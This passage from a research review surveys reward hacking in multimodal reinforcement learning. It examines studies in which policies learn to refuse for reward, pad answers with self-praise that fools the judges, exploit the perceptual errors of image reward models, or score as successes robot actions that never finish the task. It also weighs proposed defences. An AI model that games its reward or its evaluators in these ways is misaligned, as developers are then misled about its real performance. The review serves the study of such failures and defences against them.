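Yao and colleagues observed this pattern in several runs and take it as proof that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was sound. If the fine-tuned model had already failed on 30 of those 36 questions, training would have created only six new failures. Counting the questions where a sound response turned into a hacking one would show how many failures were new.

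The reward-oracle gap is better evidence that training does harm. The oracle scores responses from before and after reinforcement learning from 0 to 10, and the gap is the average change in score. If the scores of four responses change by −2, +1, 0 and −1, the gap is −0.5. The worse rate is the share of responses whose score falls, here 50%.

### What model size and reward design changed

The table shows reward hacking rates on the safety questions, without ambiguous ones.

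| Policy | Outcome-only (%) | Answer-aware (%) | Evidence-aware, keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward. But the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the answer-aware reward did better than the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the outcome-only reward.

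The hacking rate understates the harm, since many responses must have become worse without counting as hacking. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. The reward-oracle gap was −0.64 at 32B, compared with −0.98 at 2B. The penalty of 0.01 per word may have contributed to the worse responses, since the reward gives no credit for a fuller answer.

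With the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at every size, but only +0.01 at 8B. Even at 32B, where the average rose by 0.22, 26.4% of responses got worse.

When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to both the training and the test data, the 2B model's hacking rate with the outcome-only reward rose further, from 42.6% to 48.1%. One would expect this from a reward that gives 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it.

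On questions about charts, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. A developer who tracked only the reward would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved.

### Whether checking the image helps

The evidence-aware reward led to more hacking than the answer-aware one at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that judged whether the response was grounded in the image, and adding this visual check lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

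That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the keyword check ran on safety questions and the model judge ran on charts. Most safety failures concern whether to answer, and a visual check would do little to fix them. A fair test would run both verifiers on the same questions.

The chart judge was also the same model as the oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B. A policy trained to satisfy it may have learned to produce outputs that the model wrongly accepts, and the oracle would then count those outputs as successes. A drop of 1.5 points is small enough for this to matter.

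The harm from keywords is uncertain too. The safety test has only 320 questions, so a difference of 2.2 points is about seven responses. Four differences in the same direction are more convincing than one, and the gap at 2B was larger with ambiguous questions (30.6% against 36.7%, on 512 questions). But the keyword version adds a bonus for naming objects and a penalty for unlisted words. The penalty could discourage true statements that use other words, so the extra failures may not all come from policies naming too many objects to earn the bonus.

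The large effect of the answer-aware reward is better supported, though the oracle probably overstates it somewhat. The reward is higher for responses that use words from the reference, and the oracle grades with the same reference. Human graders who hadn't seen the reference would give a more independent measure.

All of these rewards except the chart judge were rules, which are much cruder than a trained reward model. A policy that learns to refuse because refusals are rewarded has not learned to exploit errors in a model that evaluates its answers. The study shows that a bad visual reward can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't show how much damage a model like R1-Reward would do.

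### Comparing algorithms under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues also trained policies with a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5.0 for one exact refusal sentence, 1.0 for other short refusals containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1.0 for anything else. They compared GRPO with DAPO and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

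Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model. If one of eight outputs contains the exact sentence and the rest earn −1.0, that output's advantage is 6.0 in RLOO and 2.65 in GRPO. This is consistent with the explanation that GRPO's scaling weakens the effect of extreme rewards.

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But with the 2B model, RLOO raised the reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO's policy may simply have been at an earlier stage of the same collapse. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO is safer or only slower. GRPO may also learn slowly from a good reward.

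### Training a policy against a reasoning judge

Few experiments both train a policy against a multimodal reasoning judge and check the result independently. The clearest is *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes out its reasoning and scores two answers, then used the judge's scores as the reward for training a policy with GRPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote five answers, and the judge compared every pair in both orders.

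The table shows results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy. The averages are unweighted means over seven helpfulness and safety benchmarks, including MM-Vet.

| Reward used with GRPO | Average | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Score-only reward model | 71.7 | 66.9 |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 72.0 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning judge, trained by imitation | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| Reasoning judge, trained by reinforcement learning | 78.4 | 72.9 |

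With normal training, a reasoning judge can be a good reward. It was the only one of the four rewards that raised the MM-Vet score. The untrained judge also compared answers in groups but did much worse, so training the judge seems to have mattered more than the comparisons alone.

The team then over-trained the judge and the policy, for five epochs instead of two. The policy began adding long passages that praised its own answers. GPT-4o, used as an outside judge, gave these responses very high scores and tended to repeat the praise in its assessments. When the team deleted the praise by hand, the responses scored below those of a normally trained policy.

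The oracle had the same weakness as the reward model here, so the usual comparison between the two would have missed the problem. Zhou and colleagues suspect that over-training damaged the judge's ability to read text in images, which made it rely more on what the answers claimed. Because they over-trained the judge and the policy together, the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. It also doesn't show when quality began to fall during training.

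In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), a policy was trained directly on the scores of a process reward model, which judges intermediate steps. The policy quickly learned to get high scores, and its solutions became shorter. The reward model had learned from its training labels that steps after an error are usually wrong, so writing fewer steps reduced the risk of a low score. To fix this, the developers used the scores only to detect a sudden drop within a solution, and gave a correct answer less credit if there was one.

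*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a multimodal agent to edit videos, with one reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, and another for the result. After update 30, the reward for habits kept rising while the reward for results fell, possibly because the agent spent its limited turns on inspection and reflection. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a starker case in robot control, where the reward from a vision-language model rose although the robot never completed its task.

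The video team reduced the weight of the habits reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agent then did about as well as with the results reward alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with the results reward alone. A flawed judge can therefore be useful early in training if training later relies on something more reliable.

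### Asking the policy what it sees

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, a method that tests the policy's perception with short questions a program can grade, instead of using a judge. In a preliminary experiment, ordinary GRPO reduced a model's reasoning errors on geometry problems but left its perception errors almost unchanged.

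GPT-4.1 writes the short questions in advance, from the original question and its answer. For the bicycle chart, they might be "How many bicycles did the shop sell in 2022?" and the same for 2023. During training, the policy answers this checklist five times, and the average share of right answers, P, controls what happens next:

1. If P is 0, the policy skips the main question.
2. Otherwise it answers the main question five times, and the program multiplies the advantages of those answers by P or 0.5, whichever is smaller.
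3. The policy also receives a separate GRPO update for the checklist itself, with a weight of 0.1.

PEARL's gate is fairly soft, although Yao and colleagues recommend it as an example of a hard gate. Suppose the policy always reads the 2022 bar correctly as 40 and always misreads the 2023 bar as 60. P is then 0.5, and the main question counts as much as if the policy had read both bars correctly. All five checklists contain the same mistake, so their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't learn to correct it from the checklist either.

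PEARL also applies the same multiplier to every answer to a question. If one answer of 25% comes from reading the chart correctly and another from a lucky guess, PEARL reinforces both equally. It reduces learning from questions where the policy's visual perception is poor, but doesn't identify which answers are ungrounded.

PEARL does improve accuracy. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

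| Base model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | PEARL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

The gain over GRPO is smaller for the two stronger models. For the 7B model, adding the checklist reward to GRPO raised the average by 1.6 points. Changing the filtering and removing the KL penalty added 0.9, and the gate and multiplier together added 1.2. So the gate accounts for at most about a third of the improvement, and training the policy directly to read images seems at least as important. The abstract gives the gain over GRPO on MathVerse as 6.6 points, but the paper's results table shows 4.4.

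When Zhang and colleagues generated a longer list of checklist questions from a detailed description of each image, the 7B model's average dropped from 47.9% to 45.5%. Questions tied to the problem seem to work better than questions covering everything in the image.

None of these experiments measures reward hacking, so PEARL's higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that PEARL prevents it. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it would work for counting the cars on the train but not for choosing between two good descriptions of the photograph.

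### Limits, ensembles and better-defended rewards

A KL penalty, the most common safeguard, can limit how far a policy follows a bad reward, but it doesn't correct the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. Yao and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 throughout, the same as in *DeepSeekMath*, and still found hacking rates above 40%.

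Another approach is to combine several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. According to Aouad and colleagues, ensembles and other conservative scoring methods can reduce over-optimisation. The title of a 2024 paper cited in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If three judges each accept a bad answer half the time and their errors are independent, all three accept it only 12.5% of the time. If they make the same errors because they learned the same text-only shortcut from the same preference data, all three still accept it 50% of the time. Multimodal reward models trained on one dataset may well be closer to the second case.

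Known answers give stronger protection where they exist. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a text-only study, a policy's accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward from its evaluator kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Nothing comparable seems to exist for visual questions, although it would be easy to try on counting and chart reading.

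*SophiaVL-R1* (2025) uses known answers to decide how much weight to give a judge model's scores for visual reasoning. If the judge gives unusually high scores to the reasoning behind wrong answers in a group, its scores count for less in that group. This protects against a judge that scores bad reasoning above good reasoning, but not against one that gives fabricated reasoning a high score whenever the final answer is right.

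The GLM developers required the policy to mark its final answer, so that the verifier compared only that part with the reference. They also built separate verifiers for different kinds of task, because an answer of 43.0 can match 43 in mathematics but not when the task is to copy text from an image. They recommend testing each verifier on the kinds of answer it will check during training.

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that it learns to reject the new bad answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds this into the training of a text-only reward model, which learns to give low scores to answers that a policy selects because they score highly. The reward model may become too pessimistic and reject good answers as well.

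Fixing flaws one at a time may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one worthless pattern, and in all four the policy exploited another. Exposure had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four. A developer could therefore calculate exposure to look for the next weakness before resuming training, provided the policy already produces the pattern often enough for it to appear in a sample.

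## Over-optimisation when the judge scores generated images or robot actions

An image generator makes the picture that the judge scores, and a robot's movements determine much of what the camera records. These policies can therefore exploit the judge's errors of perception directly, whereas a model that answers questions about a photograph can't change the photograph.

### When nearly equal scores drive training

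*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind UnifiedReward-Think, reports over-optimisation against the group's earlier judge, UnifiedReward. The group trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, to raise its UnifiedReward scores, and the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, a reward model based on people's choices between images, the reward also rose while the colours became heavily oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160.

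The training method was a version of GRPO for generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. The generator makes eight images for each prompt, and GRPO standardises their scores within the group, as it does for written answers. Wang and colleagues blame this standardisation. Images made from the same prompt often look alike and get almost the same score, so GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation.

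| Scores of four images | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.11 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

GRPO updates the model as strongly when a group's scores barely differ as when they differ widely, even though the small differences may be meaningless. If the judge gives darker images an extra 0.001 and the images are otherwise equal, the update depends only on darkness. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

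### Switching from scores to win rates

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The team argues that this spreads the rewards between 0 and 1, so that GRPO no longer magnifies trivial differences.

The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. Four clearly ranked images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 unless all the rewards are equal, so changing the reward can't make them smaller overall. A slight bias toward dark images could still decide every comparison between otherwise equal images.

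Win rates limit the influence of extreme scores. If the scores are 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.750, the last image has an advantage of 1.73 with raw scores and 1.34 with win rates. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65 with raw scores but 1.53 with win rates, provided the comparisons produce a consistent ranking. An image that scores highly because of a flaw in the judge therefore has less effect on training.

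A more direct test would skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does, so that the advantages in the first group would be a hundredth of those in the second. Wang and colleagues don't report this test, but they convert UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, which changes the form of the reward without changing the judge.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
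| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, and GenEval test how well images follow the prompt. Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, but only 0.7 of those points came from switching to win rates. The rest came with the change of judge to UnifiedReward-Think, which had further training, writes out its reasoning and is given both images at once. The team still calls relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because sample images became much less dark when only the switch to win rates was made. Relative comparison may explain that change, but the better judge seems to explain most of the benchmark gain.

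ImageReward and Aesthetic are automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training. Both rose even for the generators whose images the team describes as oversaturated or dark, so a developer who treated them as the true measure of image quality would have missed the problem. Either the team tested those generators before their images had degraded most, or the two measures have flaws similar to those of the training rewards.

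Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the comparison results at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. This suggests that random errors do little harm, but the test did not cover the systematic errors that cause over-optimisation.

### Extra limbs and bent tennis rackets

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards for training Janus-Pro, another open image generator. HPS scores images by human preference. GDino uses an object detector to check that the objects in the prompt appear in the image. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The team trained generators on each of these rewards, and on HPS and GDino together.

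Training with HPS as the reward produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Training with GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the middle, where a detector can easily find it. With all four rewards, the images also contained structural artefacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, which is little better than guessing. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. UnifiedReward scored the clean image higher in 86 pairs, lower in 24 and the same in 92.

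Rewards like these neither encourage nor penalise extra limbs, so artefacts can spread whenever they come with something that earns reward, such as bright colour. Two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, scored the flawed image higher in 58% and 60% of pairs, so training on them could directly encourage artefacts.

The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, of images from the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

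| Reward used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| GDino | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS and GDino each lowered GPT-4o's realism ratings when used alone, but together they raised them slightly above the original model's. The combination scored considerably better than either reward alone, but it didn't remove the artefacts, because neither reward reliably penalises them. For the 1-billion-parameter version, GPT-4o rated images as more realistic after training with any of the rewards, so the ratings don't reflect the harm visible in the images.

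In ArtifactReward, the team's remedy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is prompted with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic search improved the question's wording using about 200 examples, after which ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS and GDino raised realism from 0.570 to 0.647. Aesthetic quality fell, and Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colours.

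Other fixes constrain the generator instead of adding a judge. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called DDRL, which penalises the generator for assigning low probability to images in a dataset. This makes the generator less likely to shift from realistic images to a narrow set that scores well.

### The robot that never placed the nut

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, a vision-language model received camera frames and the task description, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. It often output 1 too early, when the arm had only picked up the nut, so the predicted reward could rise even though the arm never completed the task.

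On clips from three demonstrations, the judge was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one, even though its false-positive rate looks low. It wrongly rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but rewarded only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg.

The proposed repair, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before the robot starts training. It cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that stop at different points, each labelled as finished or unfinished. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it improves

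score = share of unfinished clips refused + 0.01 × share of finished clips rewarded.

The small weight makes avoiding false rewards the priority. For the nut task, the score rose from 0.947 to 1.0015. A judge that rejected everything would score 1.000, so the developers ran ten separate searches for each task to avoid selecting such a judge.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before → after (%) | Finished clips rewarded, before → after (%) |
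|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 14.9 |
| Put a can in a container | 26.1 → 0 | 100 → 68.8 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 → 0 | 0 → 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4 → 0 | 33.3 → 6.7 |

These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so the zeros may not hold for new attempts. On the last task, the judge also became much worse at recognising success.

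Policy training is a better test. In simulation, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and it matched the rate from training on the true reward. These runs used the judge only at the end of each attempt, while the failed nut runs used it at every step, so the results don't show that Demo2Reward would have prevented the failures in the nut runs.

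The repair can work despite many missed successes because a missed success only slows learning, while a false reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. A simpler way to make a judge stricter is to raise its threshold. In *VLAW* (2026), the judge counts an attempt as successful only if it gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives.

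In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asking the untrained judge to explain its decisions led to worse policies on both tasks tested. Training a judge to reason may work better. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write reasoning about robot videos, then used GRPO to make its estimates of progress more accurate. With those estimates as the only reward, robots learned 24 of 40 new tasks, compared with fewer than ten when GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or another model was the judge. Policies exploited the general-purpose models' perceptual errors. SOLE-R1's training also included over a million examples from robot videos, many showing failed or reversed attempts, so its advantage may not come mainly from reasoning.

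### Opening the wrong drawer

Over-optimisation can occur even when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer, a reward model for robot videos. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
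|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Beforehand, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54%. The overall figure made it look accurate because most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

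new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in other ways, with rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 0.4, the shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. Both kinds of drawer opening increase at the expense of the other failures, even though the judge never scores the wrong drawer above the right one.

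The team used this reasoning to predict results before training. In a task with a target cube and a decoy, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the decoy more often. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69%.

In the re-rendered frames in the table, every object that the instruction doesn't name is back in its original position when Robometer scores the attempt, so opening the wrong drawer looks like no progress. When the team ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, but only to 10.8% after training with re-rendered frames.

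### Which lessons apply when the image is fixed

GRPO magnifies small score differences whatever the scores measure, so this risk also applies to judges that give finely graded scores to text answers. A judge that only marks answers right or wrong avoids it, because GRPO makes no update when all the answers it compares get the same mark.

The drawer result probably carries over too. Like opening the wrong drawer, "The train has six cars" is the right kind of answer with the wrong content, and many judges would score it above an evasive or garbled answer. If a policy starts out writing mostly bad answers, training could make both correct answers and wrong answers like this one more common, even as overall accuracy rises. To check for this, a developer could sample answers from the untrained policy, sort the mistakes by type, and see which types score above average.

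A policy must control the pixels to produce dark images, oversaturated colours or duplicated limbs. One that writes text can only learn which false statements the judge accepts about the pictures it is given. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference: vision-language models tend to guess from language patterns instead of using the image, while image generators degrade colour, texture and shape.

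The fixes differ for the same reason. ArtifactReward examines only the image, so it can't detect a false answer about a real photograph. A rough equivalent of re-rendering a scene is to change a detail of the answer, or swap the image, and check whether the score changes.

Some policies that work with images fall between these cases. A model that writes code to redraw a chart controls one of the two images that Visual-ERM compares. An agent that crops a photograph could hide the part that contradicts its answer if the judge receives only the crop.
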